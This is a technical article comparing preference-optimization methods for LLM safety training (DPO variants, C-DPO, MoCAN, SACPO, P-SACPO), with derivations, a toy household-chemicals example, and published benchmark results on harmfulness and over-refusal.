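$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2,$$

where the first term is the inner product of the two sums. A higher value means more similar responses. The researchers trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, and the higher-scoring groups showed more displacement. Counting how many edits turn one response into the other did not predict it.

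### The refusal experiment

Razin and colleagues then used DPO to train two moderately safe chat models to refuse more often. They had each model generate two responses to each unsafe prompt from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark, and a judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred over non-refusals, and a general reward model ranked the two responses when they had the same label. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals.

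Training lowered refusal rates, the opposite of its intended effect. On the training prompts, the rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on held-out prompts. All the prompts were unsafe, so the drop meant more harmful compliance, not less over-refusal. Refusal rates also fell when training used only pairs of two refusals or only pairs of two non-refusals. The damage did not occur with a different set of responses to the same benchmark, which came from a range of models and had human labels.

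This is strong evidence that the choice of pairs can undo safety training, but it doesn't show that DPO on safety data usually does so. Cherednichenko and Klypa also saw the likelihood of chosen responses fall markedly when they trained Gemma-2 on PKU-SafeRLHF with DPO and with SafeDPO, so SafeDPO's swaps and discards did not prevent displacement. But across their models, both methods made harmful compliance rarer and over-refusal more common, so the lost probability may have gone to refusals. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that displaced probability tends to go to responses that were already likely under the model, which would make the outcome depend on the starting model.

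### The Falcon comparison of 2024

DPO on a harmlessness ordering can greatly reduce harmful compliance. In 2024 experiments reported in *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*, Alami, Almansoori and colleagues (2025) trained the open model Falcon 11B on 47,077 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. They compared DPO with ten other preference losses, adding "Safe-" to the start of each name.

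Their "Safe-DPO" is plain DPO on the harmlessness ordering, meaning the chosen response in each pair is the more harmless one. Unlike SafeDPO, it does not swap or discard pairs based on safety indicators, and it has no safety margin.

They measured safety with ALERT, a benchmark of harmful requests, and with a version that adds attacks such as jailbreaks. Meta's Llama Guard 3 judged the responses. IFEval tests how well a model follows explicit instructions.

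| Model | Safe responses on ALERT | Successful attacks | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 11B Instruct, before training | 64.42% | 45.60% | 0.387 |
| Safe-ORPO | 66.35% | 33.06% | not reported |
| Safe-NCA | 97.97% | 3.47% | 0.371 |
| Safe-DPO | 99.30% | 1.04% | 0.373 |
| Safe-rDPO | 99.86% | 0.06% | 0.387 |
| Safe-IPO | 99.87% | 0.07% | 0.274 |

Several losses nearly eliminated unsafe responses on ALERT, so the benchmark barely distinguished them. The data probably explain part of the difference from the refusal experiment. Falcon began with much weaker safeguards, and its training pairs came from other models rather than being mostly its own refusals.

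Alami and colleagues concluded that safety training had reduced the model's general ability somewhat, particularly in mathematics, and they favored Safe-NCA as the best balance. The evidence for mathematics is thin because Falcon's score on the MATH benchmark was already very low, falling from 0.012 before training to 0.004 with Safe-DPO. The fall in IFEval with Safe-IPO is more convincing.

The study reports no test of over-refusal. A model that declined every request would score close to 100% on ALERT, and the general benchmarks don't contain the harmless but alarming-sounding questions that trigger unnecessary refusals. The results show that plain DPO on safety pairs greatly reduces harmful compliance, but they don't show how any of the eleven losses trades off safety against unnecessary refusals.

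## How does C-DPO put a limit on average harm?

C-DPO takes its goal from Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023), which aims to make the model as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score under a limit. C-DPO replaces Safe RLHF's reinforcement learning with repeated rounds of DPO. A later method, one-shot dualization, works out the right penalty for harm in advance and then trains the final model once.

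### From a ban to a budget

Dai and colleagues first wrote down a hard constraint, under which no response to any prompt may have a cost above zero. They judged this too difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning and replaced it with an average constraint. Liu and colleagues write the resulting problem with the KL penalty from the DPO derivation:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le c_{\text{limit}}.$$

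The expectations are over prompts and the model's own responses. The natural limit is zero, the cost model's boundary between safe and unsafe, and a developer who wants more safety can set the limit lower.

A limit on average cost can still allow many harmful replies. In the household-chemicals example, the replies were a full harmful answer (A, cost +2), a helpful safe answer (B, −1), a refusal (C, −2) and a poor harmful answer (D, +1). The reference model gives each with probability 0.25, so its average cost is zero and it meets the limit, although half its replies are harmful. Safe replies to one prompt can also offset dangerous replies to another, so the proofs for these methods don't guarantee safe replies to every prompt.

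### λ as the price of harm

The Lagrangian method turns a constrained problem into an unconstrained one by charging for the constrained quantity. Let λ ≥ 0 be the price per unit of cost. The new objective is

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[c] - c_{\text{limit}}\big).$$

For a fixed λ, the term $\lambda c_{\text{limit}}$ is a constant, so this is the ordinary KL-penalized problem with $r - \lambda c$ in place of $r$. The closed-form solution from the DPO derivation carries over:

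$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_\lambda(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y))/\beta}.$$

The remaining step is to find the right λ. Write $g(\lambda) = L(\pi_\lambda, \lambda)$ for the largest value the Lagrangian can reach at a given λ. A model that meets the limit has $\mathbb{E}[c] - c_{\text{limit}} \le 0$, so the λ term never lowers its Lagrangian value. Every $g(\lambda)$ is therefore at least as large as the best objective value that a model within the limit can achieve. Liu and colleagues prove that the smallest $g(\lambda)$ equals that best value, provided some model's average harm is strictly below the limit. The proof works because the reward term is linear in the model's probabilities and the KL penalty is convex, so the objective is concave, with a single peak.

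To find the smallest $g$, one needs its slope. A small change in λ changes the price and also the best model, but $\pi_\lambda$ already maximizes $L$, so a slight shift in it makes no first-order difference. Only the price term counts:

$$\frac{dg}{d\lambda} = c_{\text{limit}} - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[c].$$

Gradient descent on $g$ therefore raises λ when the average cost exceeds the limit and lowers it when the average cost is below the limit. At the minimum, either the average cost equals the limit or λ is zero because the limit isn't binding.

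In the chemicals example with β = 1, the formula gives these ideal models:

| λ | Harmful (A or D) | Helpful and safe (B) | Refusal (C) | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 24% | 3% | 2.49 | +1.07 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 51% | 11% | 2.01 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 12% | 64% | 24% | 1.58 | −0.91 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 50% | 50% | 1.01 | −1.48 |
| 3 | 0.03% | 27% | 73% | 0.54 | −1.73 |

At λ = 0.5 the average cost is below zero, but more than a third of the replies are still harmful. The exact solution for a limit of zero is λ ≈ 0.48, where 39% of replies are harmful. This meets the constraint because C-DPO limits only the average cost, and the negative costs of replies B and C offset the positive costs of A and D.

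The good reply, B, is most likely near λ = 1.1, where the average cost is −1. To get that model, a developer would have to set the limit at −1, and the mathematics gives no reason to choose that number. Raising λ further mostly adds refusals. Because the cost can fall below zero, the objective keeps favoring extra safety after a reply is already safe, and at λ = 2 the refusal's lower cost exactly cancels its lower reward. On a harmless question where the cost model scores a refusal as slightly safer than an answer, a large enough λ would produce over-refusal in the same way.

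### Why Safe RLHF is expensive

Safe RLHF alternates between updating the language model with a variant of the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO and updating λ, the weight on harm, from the average cost of recent responses. Throughout training, the language model has to write new responses, and the reward and cost models have to score them. Each update also changes the target for the other, since a new λ changes what the language model should maximize.

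Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B, collecting new red-team prompts and labels from the second round on. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's, and human evaluators also found the final model more helpful. The gain comes from the constraint and the new data together. None of these figures measures over-refusal, which later researchers tested.

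They also compared the adaptive λ with fixed weights by training with the score $r - \nu c$ for seven values of ν from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights sacrificed one goal for the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than Safe RLHF when GPT-4 compared the outputs.

This result is slightly odd, because in theory a fixed weight equal to the final λ has the same optimal model as the adaptive method. Perhaps none of the seven fixed weights was close enough to the right one. Or perhaps PPO stops well short of the optimum, so the path of λ during training affects the outcome. If the first explanation is right, the adaptive loop is only a way to find a good λ, and a method that needs less compute would work as well.

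### The C-DPO loop

C-DPO keeps the search for λ and replaces the PPO step with DPO on relabeled pairs:

1. Score every response in the dataset with a reward model and a cost model. This happens only once.
2. For the current λ, compute $r - \lambda c$ for both responses in each pair and mark the higher one as chosen.
3. Run DPO on the relabeled pairs.
4. Sample responses from the trained model and average their costs.
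5. Adjust λ and go back to step 2.

With a step size α, the adjustment is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda - \alpha\big(c_{\text{limit}} - \widehat{\mathbb{E}}[c]\big),$$

where $\widehat{\mathbb{E}}[c]$ is the estimate from step 4. After the last round, the algorithm returns the model with the highest average reward among those that met the limit.

The loop converges quickly in the chemicals example if each round finds the ideal model. Starting from λ = 0 with α = 0.5, the average cost of 1.07 raises λ to 0.54. This is slightly too high, and the next two rounds give 0.47 and 0.48.

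Liu and colleagues prove that DPO on the new pairs recovers $\pi_\lambda$ if the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model for $r - \lambda c$, so that a response with a slightly higher score is preferred only slightly more than half the time. To save computation, their implementation departs from this in step 2 and always labels the higher-scoring response as preferred.

The labels then record which response is better but not by how much. In the chemicals example, the order of the four replies is B, A, C, D for every λ between 1/3 and 3/4, so the whole range produces the same training data. A real dataset has thousands of pairs that flip at different values of λ, so its labels change more gradually as λ changes, but they still leave out the size of each gap. The loop therefore settles on a λ that happened to work, which may not equal the λ of the theory.

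The same ordering shows that DPO with an average constraint can train a model to prefer a harmful answer to a refusal. At λ = 0.48, the solution for a limit of zero, the full harmful answer (A) scores 2.04 and the refusal (C) scores 0.96, so C-DPO would label A "chosen" and C "rejected".

### What C-DPO achieved in 2024

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, on the whole BeaverTails dataset to get their reference model. They ran C-DPO on 15,000 BeaverTails pairs with β = 0.1, a limit of zero, λ starting at 0.5 and a step size of 0.04. In each of 15 rounds, they estimated the cost from 1,000 prompts with four responses each. They used reward and cost models published by the Peking University group rather than training their own. They list this dependence on existing scoring models as a limitation, since one advantage of DPO is that it doesn't need a reward model.

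λ settled around 0.4 after eight or nine rounds. For the final test, they sampled five responses to each of 2,000 test prompts and scored them with the same two models. The figures after ± show the spread across responses.

| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1.78 ± 7.07 | 10.63 ± 19.72 |
| Plain DPO, helpfulness ordering | 6.16 ± 6.15 | 12.45 ± 18.63 |
| Beaver-v1 (one round of Safe RLHF) | 0.39 ± 6.01 | −11.64 ± 10.14 |
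| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 ± 5.79 | −9.47 ± 12.41 |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 ± 5.59 | −0.58 ± 16.70 |

The plain DPO baseline was trained on the helpfulness ordering, with the reward model choosing the winner of each pair. It had the highest reward and a higher cost than the model it started from, as in the chemicals example at λ = 0. C-DPO clearly has a lower cost than this baseline, but so would almost any method that accounts for safety. The table doesn't include DPO models trained on the harmlessness ordering or on safe-over-unsafe pairs, which would be stronger baselines.

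With λ = 1, C-DPO scored about two points worse on cost than Safe RLHF's Beaver-v1 and two and a half points better on reward. Some of the extra reward may come from a better starting model, since C-DPO was built on Llama 2 and Beaver-v1 on the older Alpaca-7B. The scores are also weak evidence because C-DPO used the same scoring models to label its training data and could have learned their mistakes.

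Liu and colleagues call the λ = 0.4 policy optimal, and it is by their criterion, but its average cost is only 0.58 below the limit, with a spread of 16.70. If the spread is a standard deviation and the costs follow a bell curve, about 49% of its responses have a cost above zero (44% if the spread is a variance). The same calculation gives about 22% for λ = 1. These numbers are rough because real cost scores are probably less smoothly distributed than a bell curve, but the chemicals example doesn't seem to have exaggerated the problem.

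In the sample outputs, the λ = 0.4 model gave step-by-step advice when asked how to smuggle illegal goods across a border, while the λ = 1 model wrote about licenses and customs clearance. Beaver-v1 also gave smuggling advice, despite its very low average cost. C-DPO controls only an estimated average, although the paper's introduction claims a "strong safety guarantee". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) raises a related problem with Safe RLHF, which has no formal guarantee on how likely the trained model is to satisfy even its average constraint.

 

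### When the price won't settle

*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) identified a flaw in how C-DPO updates λ. The theory requires λ ≥ 0, but the update rule doesn't enforce this, so λ can become negative, in which case the objective rewards harm.

This can happen in the chemicals example if the step size is too large. Starting from λ = 0 with α = 2, the first update raises λ to 2.15, where the ideal model refuses 53% of the time. Its average harm is then far below the limit, so the next update lowers λ to −0.9, where the ideal model gives a harmful answer 98% of the time. With a floor at zero, λ would still alternate between 0 and 2.15 indefinitely, and the model would alternate between mostly harmful answers and mostly refusals. Liu and colleagues used a step size of 0.04 and their λ stayed well above zero, so the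 flaw probably didn't affect their results.

### Finding λ before training

Huang and colleagues avoid the loop altogether. They observed that the function C-DPO descends one training run at a time has a closed form:

$$g(\lambda) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \log\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[ e^{\left(r(x,y) - \lambda (c(x,y) - c_{\text{limit}})\right)/\beta} \right].$$

The inner expectation is over responses from the reference model, which already exists, so one can sample responses, score them, and find the λ that minimizes $g$ without training anything. With one constraint, λ is a single number, and because $g$ is convex, any local minimum is also the global minimum. In the chemicals example, $g$ is 2.05 at λ = 0, falls to 1.79 at λ = 0.48, and rises to 3.31 at λ = 2.

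The limit is set relative to the reference model. The trained model must be safer by at least $b$ points on average, so $c_{\text{limit}} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[c] - b$, where $c$ is the cost that measures harm. When a cost model is available, this is equivalent to an absolute limit. A relative limit also makes sense when the only data are comparisons between responses, which don't determine the zero point of the cost scale.

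The MoCAN algorithm uses existing reward and cost models. It samples responses from the reference model, finds λ, relabels the preference pairs by $r - \lambda c$ and runs DPO once. It draws each label at random with the Bradley–Terry probability, as the theory requires, whereas C-DPO always prefers the response with the higher score.

The second algorithm, PeCAN, needs no scoring models. It first trains one model with DPO on the helpfulness ordering and another on the safety ordering. It then uses the two models' log-ratios to the reference in place of $r$ and $-c$. If both runs reach their ideal solutions, each log-ratio equals the hidden score divided by β, up to a constant for each prompt. Finally, PeCAN finds λ and trains a third model on relabeled pairs. It therefore takes three DPO runs, so "one-shot" is a slightly inaccurate description.

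Huang and colleagues tested whether training with the predicted λ produces the predicted safety. They sampled 128 responses from Alpaca-7B for each of 1,000 prompts, computed λ for eight margins, and trained one MoCAN model per margin on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K with β = 0.1.

| λ | Predicted safety gain | Measured gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
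| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions fall inside the measured interval, one of them right at its edge. At λ = 0.50 and 0.90, the trained model was a little safer than predicted. This is good agreement for a calculation that does not use the trained model, and it supports the idea that a fixed λ is enough once one has the right value. However, the cost model produced both the predictions and the measurements, so the test checks the optimization but not whether people would find the responses safer.

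The prediction needs many samples per prompt. With β = 0.1, a response that scores one point higher gets about 22,000 times the weight, so the estimate for each prompt depends mostly on the few best responses in the sample. Huang and colleagues found that λ came out too high with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially for strict margins. This is probably because small samples miss the rare responses that are both safe and helpful. About 600 prompts were enough for reasonably large margins.

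GPT-4 Turbo compared each model with Alpaca-7B, judging helpfulness on ordinary requests and safety on red-team prompts. The baselines were Beaver-v1 and models trained with plain DPO on either the helpfulness or the safety ordering. At any given level of helpfulness, MoCAN was the safest of the methods compared. PeCAN did slightly worse, which Huang and colleagues attribute to log-ratios that tracked the human preferences poorly.

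The MoCAN comparison is better evidence than C-DPO's table because it includes a safety-trained DPO baseline, an outside judge and a range of λ values. But it compares a sweep of MoCAN models with only a few DPO models, so most of the plain DPO frontier is missing. Ordinary requests also don't reveal over-refusal well, since few of them sound dangerous.

MoCAN took about 15 hours per model on a single 48 GB A6000 graphics card. Dai and colleagues reported no running time for Safe RLHF, so Huang and colleagues extrapolated from another constrained method and guessed 40 to 60 hours on a more powerful card. Liu and colleagues reported no running time for C-DPO. MoCAN draws 128,000 responses, compared with 60,000 over C-DPO's 15 rounds, but it needs fewer training runs and can reuse the same samples to compute λ for a different limit.

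### Primal-dual methods since 2024

Methods that update the model and λ in turn are called primal-dual. Of the later work on them, *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) is the closest to C-DPO. As its title indicates, it combines primal-dual updates with DPO and proves that they converge.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses the kind of cycling described above. Many convergence proofs cover only the average of all the models produced during training, so they are of little use to a developer who wants to deploy the last one. The paper describes guarantees for the last model as an open question in constrained alignment and, according to its title, proves that the last model converges.

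*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) drops the reward model but keeps reinforcement learning. It proves convergence for conversations of flexible length, whereas Safe RLHF and C-DPO treat each response on its own. A convergence proof for any of these methods would make the search for λ more reliable, but it wouldn't change the λ table, in which the model that exactly meets a limit of zero gives harmful answers 39% of the time.

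## How does SACPO train for helpfulness and safety in two steps?

SACPO runs DPO on the helpfulness rankings, then again on the harmlessness rankings with the first model as the reference. Unlike C-DPO, it needs no repeated relabeling or scoring models. Wachi and colleagues proved that two ideal runs solve the same average-constrained problem, provided the second uses the right λ, the weight of the penalty on harm.

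### Why two steps can equal one

Let $\pi_r$ be the model that ideal helpfulness training produces, so that $\pi_r$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$. Let $\lambda^*$ be the price at which the constraint holds. Theorem 1 of the SACPO paper states that the best model under the constraint is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Y(x)}\, \pi_r(y \mid x)\, e^{-\lambda^* c(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Y(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. (The paper uses a safety function g, which is −c here.) The proof takes the solution from the C-DPO derivation and splits its exponential in two:

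$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y) - \lambda^* c(x,y))/\beta} \;=\; \underbrace{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}_{\text{proportional to } \pi_r}\; e^{-\lambda^* c(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Helpfulness and safety can be trained in separate steps only because the KL penalty, which measures distance from the reference model, gives an exponential solution that splits into one factor for each goal. If there are several safety functions, each adds one factor and one training stage.

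The theorem also dictates the settings of the second stage. In the DPO derivation, the best model was the reference model times an exponential of the score divided by β. Here $\pi_r$ stands where the reference stood, −c is the score, and $\beta/\lambda^*$ has replaced β. Solving for the score gives

$$-c(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{\lambda^*} \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)} + \frac{\beta}{\lambda^*} \log Y(x).$$

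Subtracting this expression for two responses cancels $Y(x)$, just as $Z(x)$ canceled before. If $y_s$ is the safer response of a pair and $y_u$ the less safe one, the second-stage loss is therefore

$$\mathcal{L}_2(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\, \log \sigma\left( \frac{\beta}{\lambda} \left[ \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_s \mid x)}{\pi_r(y_s \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_u \mid x)}{\pi_r(y_u \mid x)} \right] \right).$$

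A higher λ makes β/λ smaller, which weakens the pull towards the helpful model, so safety training can change it more. If the second stage used the original model as its reference instead of the helpful model, its ideal result would be the model for safety alone, whatever the first stage had done. In the household-chemicals example with λ = β = 1, that model refuses 70% of the time.

### The algorithm and its data

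1. Pick a loss that suits the helpfulness data and train the reference model with strength β. The result is $\pi_r$.
2. Pick a loss that suits the safety data and train $\pi_r$ further, with $\pi_r$ as the reference and strength β/λ.

The loss can be DPO or KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization). KTO trains on single responses labeled desirable or undesirable, so it needs no preference pairs. It takes the same implicit reward as DPO, β times the log-ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's, and compares it with a baseline, β times the KL divergence between the two models. The loss falls as the rewards of desirable responses rise above the baseline and those of undesirable responses drop below it. KTO could therefore train the second stage with safety indicators alone.

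The two datasets can also have different prompts and responses, because neither stage of SACPO combines reward and cost scores. C-DPO needs both scores for the same response to compute r − λc. With SACPO, a developer can check the model between stages, or start from an open model that someone else has trained to be helpful.

But Theorem 1 assumes that each stage reaches its ideal model on every prompt, and a loss over pairs constrains the model only on the responses in the data. If the safety data contain no ordinary questions, the second loss does not directly preserve the model's answers to them.

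### The toy example in both orders

In the household-chemicals example with λ = 1 and β = 1, helpfulness training multiplies each probability by $e^{r}$ and safety training multiplies it by $e^{-c}$, with rescaling after each stage. The final probabilities are the same whichever stage comes first, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter.

| Model | A: full harmful | B: helpful safe | C: refusal | D: poor harmful |
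|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Helpfulness first: after stage 1 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Helpfulness first: after stage 2 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Safety first: after stage 1 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Safety first: after stage 2 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.03 |

For reply A, the helpfulness-first route gives 0.644 × $e^{-2}$ = 0.087, which needs no rescaling because the values for the four replies already sum to 1. The safety-first route gives 0.0128 × $e^{3}$ = 0.256, which becomes 0.087 when divided by the four-reply total of 2.94.

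The order of the two stages matters if the second falls short, because the models produced by the first stage differ so much. If the second stage achieves only half its intended effect, training for helpfulness first leaves 38% harmful answers and 11% refusals, while training for safety first leaves 8% harmful answers and 46% refusals.

### What SACPO achieved in 2024

Wachi and colleagues started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B and trained on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. Each stage took about an hour on a workstation with eight A100 GPUs. GPT-4 compared every trained model with the starting model, using 129 ordinary prompts from AlpacaEval for helpfulness and 83 red-team prompts for harmlessness. Dai and colleagues had used red-team prompts for both, but Wachi and colleagues thought that safe models scored too high on helpfulness in early tests with such prompts.

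| Model | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF (Beaver-v1) | 59.6% | 69.2% |
| Plain DPO, helpfulness ordering, β = 0.1 | 79.2% | 49.0% |
| Plain DPO, harmlessness ordering, β = 0.01 | 60.5% | 81.1% |
| SACPO, DPO then DPO, β/λ = 0.1 | 73.1% | 57.2% |
| SACPO, DPO then DPO, β/λ = 0.05 | 72.2% | 69.7% |
| SACPO, DPO then DPO, β/λ = 0.025 | 68.5% | 80.5% |
| SACPO, DPO then DPO, β/λ = 0.01 | 62.7% | 79.3% |
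| SACPO, KTO then DPO, β/λ = 0.025 | 72.5% | 78.9% |

The paper mainly compares SACPO with Safe RLHF, and several SACPO models beat Safe RLHF on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Plain DPO trained on the harmlessness ordering also beats Safe RLHF on both, so it is the harder baseline. Compared with this baseline, SACPO at β/λ = 0.025 gains eight points of helpfulness and loses less than one point of harmlessness. At β/λ = 0.01, SACPO performs almost the same as the baseline, as if the second stage had overwritten most of what the model learned in the first.

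An eight-point gap is suggestive, not decisive. The published spreads are mostly about one point, but they come from GPT-4 judging the same responses three times. With so few prompts, the choice of prompts alone adds a standard error of about four points to each figure. Plain DPO also appears at only one β per ordering, so its frontier is missing. As in the MoCAN tests, ordinary helpfulness prompts are a poor test of over-refusal. The XSTest scores of SACPO and P-SACPO, discussed with the direct comparisons, measure it better.

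SACPO allows a different loss at each step, but only some combinations worked well. KTO for helpfulness followed by DPO for safety did well, but DPO for helpfulness followed by KTO for safety scored between 45.4% and 53.0% on harmlessness, about the same as the untrained model. Wachi and colleagues suspect that KTO doesn't suit safety training but don't explain why.

They also tested two other starting models. With Llama 2 7B they used HH-RLHF, which has separate comparisons for each goal and so could properly test the claim about separate datasets. Helpfulness training made the model noticeably more harmful. Safety training then made it less harmful than it had been before helpfulness training, but slightly less helpful. With Pythia-6.9B and PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, the second stage improved harmlessness a lot and helpfulness slightly.

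Nguyen and colleagues reran SACPO in 2026 on two newer small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B. It made both models safer but less helpful than supervised fine-tuning did. Their own method, BSO, beat SACPO on both measures. They count multi-stage training among the "ad-hoc modifications" that earlier methods rely on. That seems unfair to SACPO's objective, which Theorem 1 derives from the constrained problem, though needing a second training run is a real drawback. Because they designed BSO, their comparison is not independent, and it shows only one SACPO model per starting model rather than a range of λ values.

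### Does the order matter in practice?

Wachi and colleagues also trained for safety first and helpfulness second, and found broadly comparable results with some unexplained gaps. Most of these runs don't test the theorem. In either order, the ideal final model depends on two strengths, one for each goal, so a fair comparison needs the same two strengths in both orders. The helpfulness-first runs fixed the helpfulness strength at 0.1 and varied the safety strength. The safety-first runs fixed the safety strength at 0.01 and varied the helpfulness strength. The two sets overlap only where helpfulness has 0.1 and safety has 0.01:

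| Order | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness first | 62.7% | 79.3% |
| Safety first | 67.2% | 80.7% |

The paper's results table labels the safety-first run 0.05, apparently a mistake for 0.1. The choice of prompts alone could produce differences about this large, so the one matched pair is consistent with the theorem.

The worst gap came from the safety-first run with both strengths at 0.01, which won only 42.8% of helpfulness comparisons. Plain DPO on the harmlessness ordering had won 60.5%, so the helpfulness stage had made the model less helpful. No helpfulness-first run used the same strengths, so this result can't show whether the order of the stages mattered, but it does show that real training can move in the opposite direction from the ideal. The researchers suggest that optimization error or the limits of what the network can represent may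 be responsible. Over-optimization seems a likely cause because the pull towards the reference model was so weak.

Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, proved a more general version of the order result that covers any number of datasets and a family of losses including DPO and IPO. Each dataset adds a fixed amount to the log-ratios between responses, whichever model that stage of training starts from. They also trained four small models with IPO on three, six or nine datasets in three different orders. Changing the order changed the models' preferences by at most twice as much as retraining with a different random seed.

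The proof assumes that each stage's loss has a finite minimum. The DPO loss has none when one response always wins, as safe responses do against unsafe ones in the BeaverTails harmlessness ranking, so the strength of a safety stage depends on when training stops. IPO avoids this problem by using a squared loss that is smallest at a fixed gap between the two responses. The experiment's datasets measured general response quality, with no direct conflict between helpfulness and safety.

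### P-SACPO: averaging weights instead of retraining

SACPO has no step that finds λ. The 2024 experiments tried four values of β/λ, each of which required another second-stage run. Wachi and colleagues rejected C-DPO's approach of updating λ between runs because each update needs more training and a noisy evaluation. Their alternative, P-SACPO, trains one second stage with a deliberately high price $\bar\lambda$ and then averages the parameters (the network's weights) of the two models:

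$$\theta_q = q\,\theta_{\text{safe}} + (1-q)\,\theta_{\text{helpful}}, \qquad 0 \le q \le 1.$$

Here $\theta_{\text{helpful}}$ comes from the first stage and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ from the second. A developer can test many values of q without further training. This assumes that the right Lagrange multiplier lies between 0 and $\bar\lambda$.

There is a simple reason to expect this to work. Suppose that averaging the parameters averaged the models' log-probabilities too. By Theorem 1, the two models' log-probabilities differ by $-\bar\lambda c/\beta$ plus a constant for each prompt, so the average would be

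$$\log \pi_q(y \mid x) = \log \pi_r(y \mid x) - \frac{q\bar\lambda}{\beta}\, c(x,y) + \text{constant}.$$

This is exactly the ideal model for λ = $q\bar\lambda$. In the chemicals example, averaging the log-probabilities of the models for λ = 0 and λ = 2 gives the model for λ = 1, which assigns B a probability of 0.64. Real networks aren't linear in their parameters, so averaging the parameters only approximates this, but the approximation may be reasonable when fine-tuning has changed them only a little.

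For the test, $\bar\lambda$ was 10, since the first stage used β = 0.1 and the second used β/λ = 0.01.

| Model | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0 (first stage only) | 79.2% | 49.0% |
| q = 0.25 | 79.8% | 54.5% |
| q = 0.5 | 78.7% | 65.1% |
| q = 0.75 | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| q = 1 (second stage, no averaging) | 62.7% | 79.3% |

The model at q = 0.75 has the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness in the paper. Raising q to 1 lowers helpfulness by almost 14 points and raises harmlessness by only 2.5. By the formula above, q = 0.75 corresponds to β/λ of about 0.013, yet the averaged model is much more helpful than the models trained directly at 0.01 and 0.025. Averaging could not have done better if direct training had reached its optimum, so part of the helpfulness lost in the second stage was probably due to imperfect training and not necessary for safety.

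A cruder method merges two plain DPO models, one trained on each ordering. Its safest version reached 69.4% on helpfulness and 69.0% on harmlessness, well behind P-SACPO at q = 0.75. Among versions that favor helpfulness, however, the cruder method did better, with 81.6% on helpfulness and 58.8% on harmlessness, compared with 79.8% and 54.5% for P-SACPO at q = 0.25.

### Does the second stage erode the first?

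*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (Bhandari, Fay et al., 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two stages of DPO, in both orders. As in SACPO, the model from the first stage was the reference for the second. Both stages used β = 0.3, which corresponds to λ = 1. The paper measures accuracy as the share of held-out pairs on which training raised the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's, compared with the original model. No change would give 50%.

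| Data and order | Helpfulness accuracy, stage 1 → stage 2 | Harmlessness accuracy, stage 1 → stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness first | 66.1% → 55.4% | 41.1% → 59.7% |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness first | 38.1% → 57.8% | 67.0% → 61.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness first | 67.3% → 57.4% | 73.5% → 95.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness first | 51.4% → 58.7% | 95.6% → 95.9% |

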